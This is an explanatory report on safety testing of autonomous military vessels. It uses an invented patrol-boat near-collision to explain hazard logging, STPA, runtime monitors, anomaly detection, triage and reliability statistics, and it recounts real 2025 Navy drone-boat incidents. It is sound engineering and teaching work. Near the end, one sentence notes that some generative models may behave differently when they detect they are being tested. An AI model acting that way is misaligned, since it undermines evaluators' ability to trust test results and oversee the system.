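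This works fairly well for a pump, because pumps wear out and thousands of similar ones have run before, so engineers can estimate how often one will fail. The invented boat's stopping rule is software, which does not wear out. It will fail whenever another craft approaches fast enough, on every boat that uses it. The chance of that depends on the traffic in the harbour, and failure records from other software help little in estimating it.

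For this reason the standard does not let engineers rate software by severity and probability alone. They first place each software function in one of five categories, according to how much control it has over hardware that could cause a mishap:

- Autonomous software controls the hardware and leaves nobody a reliable chance to detect a problem and step in.
- Semi-autonomous software also has control, but leaves time for an independent safeguard or an operator to act.
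- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands in a system with independent means of preventing the mishap.
- Influential software produces information that people use in decisions but that does not itself require action to avoid a mishap.
- The remaining category is for software with no effect on safety.

The engineers combine this category with the severity of the worst mishap to get a criticality index, which sets how much analysis and testing the software needs. If the programme skips that work, the omission counts as a risk. An earlier conference briefing, also titled *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), cites a 2010 department handbook on software safety and a NATO publication on munitions computers as the basis for this part of the standard. It also notes that programmes must assess software's contribution to risk.

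The navy in the example had rated the steering software as semi-autonomous because a supervisor could stop the boat. But when the supervisor pressed the stop button on mission 23, it cut an engine that the software had already cut, which casts doubt on the rating. Because a collision could kill, the software gets the highest index whether it is rated semi-autonomous or autonomous, and the developer has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing.

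This scheme suits the hand-written rules better than the vision component. An analyst can read the stopping rule and find the mistake, but a learned classifier has no written rule to check. The Department of Defense guide on unmanned systems supplements the standard with precepts for autonomy and AI, and recommends that programmes record where and why they depart from those precepts. Degree of control is still a sensible starting point for a learned component because it reflects how much damage a mistake could do, although it gives little indication of how likely the mistake is.

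### From the event to the hazard log

A hazard is a condition rather than an event, so somebody has to work out what condition caused the near collision. In the example, the cause was a simple calculation that an engineer had made for the wrong situation.

The boat was travelling at 5 metres per second and needed 40 metres to stop. The engineer who wrote the rule assumed that the other craft would stay where it was, so he had the boat cut its engine at 90 metres to leave the required 50. Braking steadily, the boat would take 16 seconds to stop. In that time the support craft, approaching at 4 metres per second, would cover 64 metres. The two craft would have travelled 104 metres between them but were only 90 metres apart, so they would have collided if the coxswain had not swerved.

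The boat is dangerous because it heads for approaching craft while allowing only for its own stopping distance. The danger would be just as real if everyone had predicted this behaviour. A fisherman who steered towards the boat at the same speed as the support craft would also be in danger.

The worst credible mishap is a collision that throws someone into the water and kills them, so the severity is catastrophic. One near collision in 23 missions allows only a rough estimate of the probability, and the safety engineer chooses "occasional". The initial risk is therefore high.

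The test director must now decide how to handle the remaining 37 missions. The Department of Defense standard defines "event risk" as the risk from a hazard during a particular event, such as an operational test, with specified hardware and software. The same hazard can therefore have one rating for the test and another for years of service. The standard also ranks remedies, with design changes at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. The best remedy here is a new stopping rule that accounts for the other craft's speed, but the remaining missions would then test different software from the first 23. The navy therefore leaves the software unchanged for the test, orders the support craft to stay at least 300 metres away, and caps the boat's speed near any other vessel.

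The findings go into the hazard log, which the standard calls a hazard tracking system. William Thacker of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton notes in a briefing that the standard requires this system to be "closed-loop" and prescribes its data elements. "Closed-loop" means that engineers follow each hazard through to a verified remedy and a formal decision on the risk that remains. The invented entry might look like this:

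| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The boat heads for approaching craft and allows only for its own stopping distance |
| Possible mishap | Collision that kills or injures people aboard the other craft |
| Causal factors | No label for the support craft; stopping rule ignores other craft's speed; coxswain's orders to stay close |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, occasional: high |
| Measures for missions 24 to 60 | Support craft stays 300 metres away; speed cap near other vessels |
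| Event risk with those measures | Catastrophic, remote: serious |
| Measure before the boat enters service | New stopping rule, followed by a new test with moving craft |
| Target risk | Catastrophic, improbable: medium |
| Status | Open; risk accepted for the test only, with software version 4 |

The "remote" rating in the table reflects a judgement that the speed cap and the new orders will work, and a cautious official might disagree. Somebody with the right authority must accept the risk before the boat sails again. The department's acquisition rules determine who that is and require more senior people to accept higher risks. The official can accept the risk, demand further measures or stop the test. In the example, she accepts the risk for the 37 missions but not for service, so the developer still has to fix the rule.

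### When every part works

The danger on mission 23 came from the combination of the vision component, the steering software and the coxswain's actions, so a search for a broken part would find nothing. The vision component correctly reported a craft it could not identify, the steering software followed its rules, and the coxswain followed his orders.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is designed to find hazards of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines must keep a process within limits by giving the right commands at the right times. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes four steps, which an analyst could apply to the boat as follows.

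1. Define the losses, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. The loss here is an injury to anyone on the water. The hazard is that two vessels are closer together than the distance they need to stop, and the constraint is that the boat must never let this happen, whatever the other vessel does.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. The supervisor commands the boat, its software commands the engine and rudder, and the test director commands the coxswain by radio. The drawing would show no link between the boat's software and the coxswain, although each needed to know what the other was about to do.
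3. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that creates a hazard, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. The boat's turn towards an approaching craft was a command that created a hazard. The engine cut at 90 metres came too late, and it also lasted too long, since a boat without power cannot easily steer clear.
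4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to those actions. In this case, the software had no data on the other craft's speed and no way to mark a craft as belonging to the navy.

The last step requires Sparrow and colleagues' distinction between an incorrect world model and an incomplete one. A system's world model is the information about its surroundings that it uses to make decisions. The boat's model was incomplete. Everything in it was true, including the entry for an unidentified craft, but it lacked facts needed for a safe decision. Classifying more accurately with the existing labels would not have helped.

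The guidebook supports STPA with a 2023 case study by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas. A team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the aircraft flew. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some concerned ambiguities in the handover between the autonomous controller and the human, and a transition manoeuvre that was meant to be safe but might not have been. The supervisor's stop button on the invented boat has a similar weakness.

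The figures are good evidence that the required reviews had missed issues, but they do not show how many of the 50 would have caused harm or how many another team would have found. The guidebook acknowledges that results vary with the analysts' skill and that STPA does not directly produce probabilities or severities, so an analyst still needs a method such as the one in MIL-STD-882E to decide which findings matter most. STPA can be especially useful before a test because each unsafe control action it identifies can go on the list of predictions. If somebody had drawn the diagram before mission 1, the test director might have known about the turn as early as the developer did.

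### Whether to record harmless surprises

The manual requires unexpected behaviour to be documented, with no exception for harmless cases, but testers have reasons to want one. Suppose they write 20 predictions for each of the 60 missions, and one in twenty turns out wrong for a trivial reason, such as a careless estimate of the tide. They will have 60 trivial surprises to investigate alongside the turn towards the support craft, and people who read dozens of trivial entries stop reading carefully. A long list also gives a programme's critics an easy number to quote, which encourages developers to predict as little as possible. Engineers may also correct unexpected behaviour that was an improvement, as the detour round the barge showed.

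The case for recording them is stronger, mainly because testers often cannot tell at the time which surprises are harmless. The outcome of mission 23 depended on a coxswain paying attention. The cause of a strange turn may also matter more than the turn itself, because every boat with the same software shares that cause, whereas a sailor's odd habit usually affects only one boat. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment across a force.

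A reasonable compromise is to record every departure from a written prediction in one line, with the time, the software version and whose prediction was wrong, and to investigate fully only when somebody can describe how the departure could plausibly lead to a mishap. Someone other than the developer should decide which cases get a full investigation. The short entries take little effort and let testers look for patterns later, which the Department of Defense guidebook also recommends for failures.

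Suppose the invented boat had made the same turn on mission 9, when the support craft was at anchor. It would have stopped 50 metres away, as its rules required. If nobody had logged the turn, the test director would have had no reason to keep the support craft back on mission 23. A one-line entry would have given him fourteen missions to ask what the boat would do if the support craft was moving.

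## How unexpected behaviour is detected and recorded

To log the boat's turn on mission 9, someone would have had to notice it, know that it contradicted a prediction and keep the data. The Department of Defense manual leaves most of the method to testers. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems gives more practical advice, but the department calls it "not a directive" and wrote it mainly for developmental testing.

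The table gives a workable ten-step procedure. The middle column lists the manual's content on each step. A programme could skip most of the right-hand column without breaking any rule.

| Step | What the manual contains | What engineering practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Model card and quantified bounds, but no list of predictions | Dated predictions from named people, with tolerances |
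| Instrument | A duty to collect data on how the system perceives, processes and acts, but no list of signals | Every input to a decision, recorded against one clock |
| Detect | A duty to document unexpected behaviour, but no set way of noticing it | Monitors, comparisons between models, human reviewers |
| Preserve | A duty to identify changes through data and model versions | A copy of the logs made before anyone edits them |
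| Triage | A risk assessment for the whole programme, but no scale for single events | One line for each departure, and a full investigation of those that could hurt someone |
| Reproduce | Simulation to explore failure states | Replay of the recorded inputs, then variations on them |
| Find the cause | A duty to evaluate the consequences of errors, but nothing on tracing causes | Changing one factor at a time |
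| Correct | No procedure | Few changes per version, each with a stated reason |
| Retest | A duty to identify regression tests when models are retrained | The failed case again, along with cases that used to work |
| Report | A reference to other department rules | One record that developer and testers both use |

Regression tests repeat old tests on new software to check that nothing has got worse. The manual requires test organisations to automate them as far as possible.

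### What the boat has to record

To reconstruct a decision, a tester needs to know what the boat sensed, what its software made of that and what people were telling it to do. For the invented patrol boat, the log should contain:

- sensor inputs, including the exact camera frames that the vision component received
- internal estimates, such as which craft the software had found and how far away it placed them
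- the confidence score for each label, including the labels that lost
- the chosen action and the rule that produced it
- the versions of the software and the vision model, with their settings
- every operator command, even one that had no effect, from every station able to control the boat
- the time of each entry, on clocks that agree

The guidebook calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. It is most useful for diagnosis. A boat that ignores a dinghy looks the same from the quay whether the cause is a coding error, too little training data or a dirty lens, but testers can use the internal log to tell these causes apart. With a learned component, however, the log may show that the classifier gave "raft" a score of 31 per cent without showing why. The guidebook also warns of high costs and more data than testers can handle.

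Small differences between clocks can make test records misleading. On mission 23 the boat and its support craft were closing at 9 metres per second, so a two-second disagreement between two logs would put the craft 18 metres out of place. A clock error could also reverse the order of events. The supervisor pressed stop three seconds after the software had cut the engine. If the shore clock had been four seconds slow, she would have appeared to cut the engine herself.

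Video takes up most of the storage. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes a second, or 1.3 terabytes in a two-hour mission and roughly 80 terabytes in 60 missions. Compression greatly reduces this, but it alters the image slightly, and a classifier may respond differently to the result. One compromise is to keep compressed video of everything and raw frames only for the minutes around any alarm or intervention, although testers would then have no raw frames of an event that nobody noticed at the time.

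A collision on Lake Erie in August 2024 shows how recordings can be missing when they are needed. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, a small research boat was holding its position under the remote control of a pilot working from home, with its navigation cameras and video recording turned off. A recreational boat hit it at about 20 knots. The research boat broke up, so even a recording stored on board might not have survived. The collision was not an AI failure. The US accident investigators, whose recommendations are reported in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026), were mainly concerned that other boaters could hardly see the craft, but they also found that nobody had monitored it adequately while it held position. The patrol boat's testers would benefit from recording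 during the dull parts of a mission and sending the most important data ashore as they go.

### Deciding what was right

Even a complete log does not show which behaviour was wrong. Testers call the means of deciding this a test oracle. A pocket calculator can be checked against arithmetic, but a boat in a busy harbour may have several reasonable courses. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper on testing military AI, describes a comprehensive oracle for machine learning as often infeasible. Written predictions help only in situations that somebody foresaw, so testers also rely on four partial substitutes.

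#### Differential testing

Testers can compare similar systems and investigate where they disagree. Suppose the navy runs 10,000 harbour images through the boat's vision component and through a second classifier, which another company trained on different pictures, and the two disagree on 300. A reviewer can then look at only those 300, and no one has to label the images beforehand.

The 2024 paper describes DeepXplore, which applies this idea to neural networks. Software testers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run. DeepXplore similarly measures how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate, so it needs access to the inside of the network. A simpler use of the idea is to compare a model with the version engineers have compressed to fit the boat's computer, since testers should consider the effects of such compression under the Department of Defense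 manual.

This method is limited because agreement between the classifiers is only weak evidence that they are right. If both companies left inflatables off their lists of labels, both classifiers might label the support craft a raft, and the comparison would not detect the error.

#### Metamorphic testing

Even when nobody knows the right output for an image, testers may know how the output should change when they change the image. If they mirror a picture of a dinghy, the vision component should report the same dinghy at the same distance on the other side. If it reports a buoy instead, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. DeepTest, another technique in the 2024 paper, generates difficult test images by changing brightness, contrast, scale, position and rotation.

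Testers need some knowledge of the sea to judge whether the relation is true. Mirroring is a fair test of the vision component but a poor test of a boat's steering. Under the international collision rules, a power-driven vessel normally gives way to another that crosses from its starboard side, so the correct manoeuvre in a mirrored scene may not be the mirror image of the original manoeuvre. The test also misses consistent mistakes, such as identifying the dinghy as a buoy in both pictures.

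#### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the system against written rules while it operates. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term "runtime assurance" for a version that can also take control and steer the system into a safe state. This version is a layer of predictable software around the autonomous system.

For the patrol boat, the rule could be that the gap to any craft must exceed the boat's stopping distance, plus the distance the other craft will cover while the boat stops, plus 50 metres. For a craft at anchor, the minimum gap is 40 + 0 + 50 = 90 metres, the figure the engineer used. For the support craft on mission 23, it is 40 + 64 + 50 = 154 metres. At a closing speed of 9 metres per second, the monitor would have reacted about seven seconds before the boat cut its engine.

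To apply this rule, the monitor needs the other craft's speed, which the boat's software does not estimate. A satellite tracker could supply the speed of the support craft, but a fishing boat would not carry a navy tracker, so the monitor would also need a radar. If it relied on the boat's own vision component, it would repeat that component's mistakes. According to the guidebook, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

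A monitor that takes control also limits what testers can observe. If it stops the boat at 154 metres, testers never see what the boat would have done at 90 metres, so the log should include the command that the monitor overrode. If the navy removes the monitor after the test, sailors will receive a boat that nobody has tested without it.

#### Human review

People can judge behaviour that no written rule covers. An automated monitor might have reported the boat's detour round the moored barge as a departure from the planned route, but a reviewer who saw the hidden dinghy on the video could mark the detour as sound.

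Human review is slow, and experienced sailors may disagree about what good seamanship required. Hindsight can also bias reviewers, since someone who knows that two craft nearly collided will probably judge the preceding minute more harshly. Two people should therefore review the important clips separately, with each clip ending before the outcome. The sailor on duty may miss things that reviewers notice, because she has other work to do during a mission and cannot rewind.

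### Unfamiliar inputs and confident mistakes

Some monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, are meant to warn of problems before the system misbehaves by checking whether an input resembles the model's training data. The simplest raise an alarm when the classifier's confidence is low.

Confidence is a weaker guide than it looks. Many classifiers compute a raw score *z* for each label and turn the scores into percentages with the softmax formula, in which the confidence in label *k* is

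*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

With three labels and raw scores of 6, 1 and 1, the first label gets 98.7 per cent. It gets the same percentage with scores of 1, −4 and −4, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The lower scores may mean that the second image offered little evidence for any label, but this can't be seen from the percentage. Other detectors therefore use the overall level of the scores. Others measure how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes before it chooses a label.

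All these methods can miss confident errors on inputs that look familiar. Suppose a swimmer in an orange cap crosses the harbour. The vision component was trained on thousands of small orange buoys and no swimmers, and it classifies the swimmer as a buoy with 98 per cent confidence. A distance-based detector raises no alarm because the image lies among the buoys. Training rewarded the network for keeping details that separated its labels, but not for keeping those that distinguish a cap from a buoy. The detector uses only what the network kept, so it misses the difference too. If the boat's rules let it pass close to buoys, the swimmer is in danger.

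Small changes to an image can also change the label a model gives it. A slight change in glare, for example, might flip a label from "dinghy" to "buoy" even though the picture as a whole still looks ordinary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists models' sensitivity to small input changes among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

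A detector also raises false alarms, because it measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to error. For example, it raises one for a repainted ferry that the classifier still recognises. Testers who try the detector only on bizarre images, such as pictures of aircraft or fog, may get an excellent score that is a poor guide to its performance in the harbour. They should also try it on mistakes the model made in good light. On mission 23, a detector would probably have flagged the inflatable, but the alarm would have added little because the vision component had already reported the craft as unidentified.

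### How many alarms a test team can check

When anomalies are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 is anomalous, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of anomalies but wrongly flags 2 per cent of normal moments. In 100,000 moments, it would catch 90 of the 100 anomalies and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 normal moments, which is about 22 false alarms for each true one.

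If each of the 60 missions lasts two hours and the monitor checks the boat once a second, the monitor will raise about 9,000 alarms. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm would need 300 hours to check them all, and would find unexpected behaviour in about 390. She would probably start closing alarms without looking at them long before she finished.

The team could set a stricter threshold, but this usually misses more real anomalies, and true alarms would not equal false ones until the monitor flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal moments. Alternatively, the team could require three flagged seconds in a row. If errors in successive seconds were independent, this would cut false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.0008 per cent of normal moments and lower the catch rate to 73 per cent. But two pictures of the same glare taken a second apart are almost identical, so false alarms would fall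 by much less.

Grouping consecutive flagged seconds into single events works better. A reviewer can then dismiss a ten-second patch of glare once. If the average alarm lasts that long, 9,000 flagged seconds become about 900 events and 30 hours of work. The reviewer can start with alarms that occurred while another craft was close. Grouping may not lower the share of false alarms, but it leaves few enough events for a person to review.

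Missed anomalies are harder to deal with. In this example the monitor misses about 43 anomalous seconds among the roughly 423,000 that it does not flag. A reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged seconds at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Testers can work more efficiently by inserting known faults, such as a frozen camera image or a false distance reading, and counting how many the monitor catches. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends giving them an interface for doing this. The resulting catch rate applies to faults that somebody thought to insert, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of other faults.

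### From the event to the retest

Testers try to reproduce the events selected in triage. Randomness can prevent this even when the model is frozen. The 2024 paper lists differences in software library versions as one source of randomness, so testers should log those versions too.

Testers can feed the images from mission 23 back into the software to check whether it again selects the support craft. However, the images show only the course the boat took, so replaying them cannot show what would have happened if the boat had turned away. To find that out, testers need another trial at sea or a simulation in which the boat's actions change the images it receives next.

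In the example, the navy replays the recording ten times, and the software chooses the inflatable support craft each time. When an engineer labels the inflatable by hand as a known craft, the boat stays with the fishing vessel, so the missing label explains the turn. In the simulation, the boat stops 50 metres from an anchored support craft but collides with one that keeps approaching at 4 metres per second, so the stopping rule explains the danger. Adding the missing label would have prevented the turn, but the boat could still have collided with an approaching craft.

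The completed record might look like this, with the safety rating left to the hazard log:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Mission 23, 10:42:07 to 10:42:35, good light |
| Versions | Software version 4, vision model 4 |
| Prediction contradicted | Test director: "With two craft in view, the boat stays with the first until released." |
| Other expectations | Supervisor expected the same; developer, asked afterwards, would have predicted the turn |
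| Sensor inputs | Camera frames showing a fishing vessel ahead and an inflatable 200 metres behind |
| Internal estimates and confidence | Fishing vessel, 97 per cent; inflatable's best label "raft", 31 per cent, below the 60 per cent threshold, so "unidentified" |
| Chosen action | 10:42:07, turn towards nearest unidentified craft; 10:42:23, engine cut at 90 metres |
| Operator commands | 10:42:26, supervisor pressed stop; no effect, engine already off |
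| Actions of others | Coxswain kept closing under orders, then swerved at 10:42:28 |
| Outcome | Craft passed 25 metres apart at 10:42:35; nobody hurt |
| How noticed | Coxswain and supervisor saw it; no monitor fitted |
| Data kept | Raw frames, decision log, radio recording, support craft's track; clocks within 0.1 seconds |
| Reproduced | Same choice in 10 of 10 replays; collision in simulation |
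| Cause | Missing label led to the turn; stopping rule ignored the other craft's speed |
| Correction | New stopping rule, after mission 60 |
| Retest | Craft approaching from several directions and speeds, plus earlier cases with anchored craft |
| Status | Open; sent to developer, test director and safety engineer |

The entry "asked afterwards" is there so that later readers give the developer's claim less weight than a written prediction. The retest includes anchored craft because a stopping rule that works for moving vessels could make the boat too cautious to approach a stationary one.

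### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

Three US Navy events in 2025 show how hard it is for outsiders, and perhaps sometimes for insiders, to establish a cause. They were probably not operational tests in the legal sense. The Navy called the June event a training activity, and Reuters described the July one as a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The designers may have intended the boats to idle when inputs make no sense, but the motionless boats became a potential hazard to other vessels. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations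 and misleading guidance from Anduril, and warned that people could die if nobody corrected the software. The Navy maintained that the exercise had been handled safely.

Even the number of boats is unclear. The excerpt could mean all 30, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts it at over a dozen. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's reply, which mentions "several" vessels and a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argued that such events are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair point about testing, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about guidance.

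On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the incident. A Navy command told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) later attributed the command to a human participant, which went beyond the Navy's statement.

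The fullest public account is in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone boat's autonomy mode. In that mode the boat, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, had to stay 80 metres from every other object. During the three-minute incident, it sped off with the tow line still attached, then began to speed up, slow down and cross in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. The towboat capsized and its captain fell into the water. The drone then turned back and advanced towards the capsized boat. Another captain put his own vessel in the way, and a third boat picked the man up.

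If the tow line was shorter than 80 metres, the boat could not follow its rule while attached, which might explain the wild movements. It does not explain why the boat came back, and Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear. A log of the boat's internal estimates could show whether the software had detected the capsized hull or was avoiding something else. Her account also differs from the Navy's early statement on whether the message removed a lock or started an engine. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both are sensible corrections for a mistaken message, but neither would change how a boat in autonomy mode responds to a tow line.

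In July, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, David Jeans reported for Reuters that August. Reuters had video of the crash. According to the agency's account in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, two sources confirmed the footage, and Reuters matched the landscape to terrain imagery and the boat's structure and name, GARC-096, to file pictures. The Maritime Executive reported that the moving boat approached at high speed and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

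The video shows the collision but not the decision that led to it. BlackSea's boats can run autonomously or under remote control, and from the outside a boat that failed to detect an obstacle looks much like one that detected it but had no rule for responding. Jeans cites one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who attributed both the June and July incidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the accidents, so it would be wrong to treat the pause as a finding against the company's software.

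## What a limited number of trials can show

Suppose the patrol boat in the example finishes its 60 missions without a collision. The navy can use that result to estimate an upper limit on how often such boats will collide with something in service, but with only 60 missions, the limit is loose.

### An event that never happened

Call the chance of a collision on any one mission *p*. If *p* stays the same and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A boat that collided on 10 per cent of missions would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 60 without a collision, so testers can rule that rate out. A boat that collided on 2 per cent of missions would have a 30 per cent chance, so they can't rule out 2 per cent. By convention, they draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

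(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 missions, the limit is 4.9 per cent, or nearly one collision in 20 missions. The limit for *n* missions is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean missions | 95 per cent upper limit on collisions per mission |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
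| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the boat's collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 missions would take 2,995 missions without a collision, or more than four years at two missions a day. If the boat had one collision, it would need about 4,740 missions in all.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit of 4.9 per cent, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 4.9 per cent. Calculating that chance would require a view, formed before the test, of how likely the various rates were.

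By the same arithmetic, an unexpected behaviour that occurs on one mission in 20 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 60 missions, while one that occurs on one mission in 1,000 has only a 6 per cent chance. A test of this size is therefore poor at ruling out rare behaviours.

### The calculation for self-driving cars

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before testers could claim that they are about as safe as human drivers. Showing that they are slightly safer would take much longer, because testers would have to distinguish two similar rates. The paper concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds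 of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive.

More frequent events are easier to study. In a mailing-list exchange about the work, Peter Bishop read one of its graphs as showing that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to study crashes of all kinds. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars would have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

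The navy could similarly count approaches within 50 metres of another craft, which are more common than collisions. The boat had one on mission 23. If that was the only one in 60 missions, the upper limit on the rate of such approaches is 7.7 per cent per mission. To turn this into a collision rate, the navy would need to know how often a close approach ends in a collision, and one event gives almost no information about that.

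### When 60 missions count for less

Both the navy's limit and Kalra and Paddock's estimate assume that trials are independent. Suppose the navy sails five missions a day for 12 days. Within each day, the weather, the moored vessels and much of the traffic stay the same. If the five missions are so alike that the boat would have trouble on all of them or none, the navy effectively has only 12 independent trials, and the limit rises from 4.9 to 22 per cent.

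Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A system's inputs usually change gradually, so once it enters conditions it handles badly, it tends to stay in them. The boat's camera might face a low sun for 20 minutes, for example. An early error can also corrupt the software's internal state and make later errors more likely. Conditions may also become steadily harder, as they do for an aircraft flying into a storm.

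Identical copies of the software cause a similar problem. Suppose six boats sail together on ten outings and the navy counts 60 missions. The six hulls and engines differ a little, so the missions provide a good deal of evidence about mechanical faults. But every boat runs software version 4 in much the same harbour conditions, so a mistake on one boat is likely to occur on all six. For the software, the count is closer to ten trials, with a limit of 26 per cent. Similarly, the navy's ten replays of the mission 23 recording helped to establish the cause of the turn but added nothing to the estimate of how often such a turn happens.

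Doubt about independence can even make a long record without failures less persuasive. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify when unsure that trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because an unreliable system can also go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy. This is a worst-case result, and Zhao and colleagues regard the simple model as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Still, 60 missions spread over different seasons and tides are stronger evidence than 60 in one calm fortnight.

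The limit also assumes that the system does not change. A software update can break this assumption, and so can a change in how the system is operated. After mission 23, the navy capped the boat's speed near other vessels and moved the support craft back. If sailors will later use the boat without the cap, only the first 23 missions reflect how it will operate, and the limit is 12 per cent. That figure also depends on counting mission 23 as free of collisions, which it was only because a coxswain swerved.

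Finally, tests must include each condition about as often as it will occur in service. Suppose 57 of the missions took place by day and three at night, but half of all patrols in service will be at night. Three night missions without a collision are consistent with a night collision rate of up to 63 per cent. Testers often seek out difficult conditions, which helps them find faults but means their failure count no longer estimates the rate in service. Some generative models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even reproducing service conditions faithfully might not be enough.

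### Behaviour not yet seen

The calculations so far concern an event that somebody has already named. Testers also want to know how much behaviour they have yet to discover. Suppose the log for the 60 missions contains 40 unexpected events, which the testers sort into 21 kinds. Nine of these kinds occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as

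*s*/*n* = 9/40 = 22.5 per cent,

where *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of events.

This works because nine of the 40 events in the log were the only one of their kind, so each of the nine would have been new to someone who had seen the other 39. It is reasonable to expect that event 41 also has about a nine in 40 chance of being new. Since the 60 missions produced 40 events, the navy can expect to meet a new kind about once every seven missions.

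Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, proposed the estimator as a guide to whether software is ready for release. They tested it on simulated populations in which they knew the true probability. With 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent and the true average was 27.7 per cent. With 50 reports, the figures were 8.1 and 7.7 per cent.

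The "upper bound" estimate is slightly too high on average, which suits a cautious tester, but it often falls below the true value. In individual samples, it matched or exceeded the true value only 53 per cent of the time with 25 reports and 57 per cent with 50. A navy that relied on a single estimate would therefore have nearly an even chance of underestimating what it had missed. The two researchers suggest adding a margin for sampling error.

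The estimate also depends on how testers sort events into kinds, even when the boat's behaviour is the same. Suppose two of the nine single events are a turn towards an inflatable and a turn towards a kayak. If testers merge them into "turn towards a craft with no label", only seven kinds occurred once, and the estimate falls to 17.5 per cent. It rises to 100 per cent if they define kinds so narrowly that no two events match, and probably falls to zero if they use only two broad kinds, "steering" and "vision". Testers should therefore fix their sorting rules before they look at the log, and ask a second person to sort the events separately.

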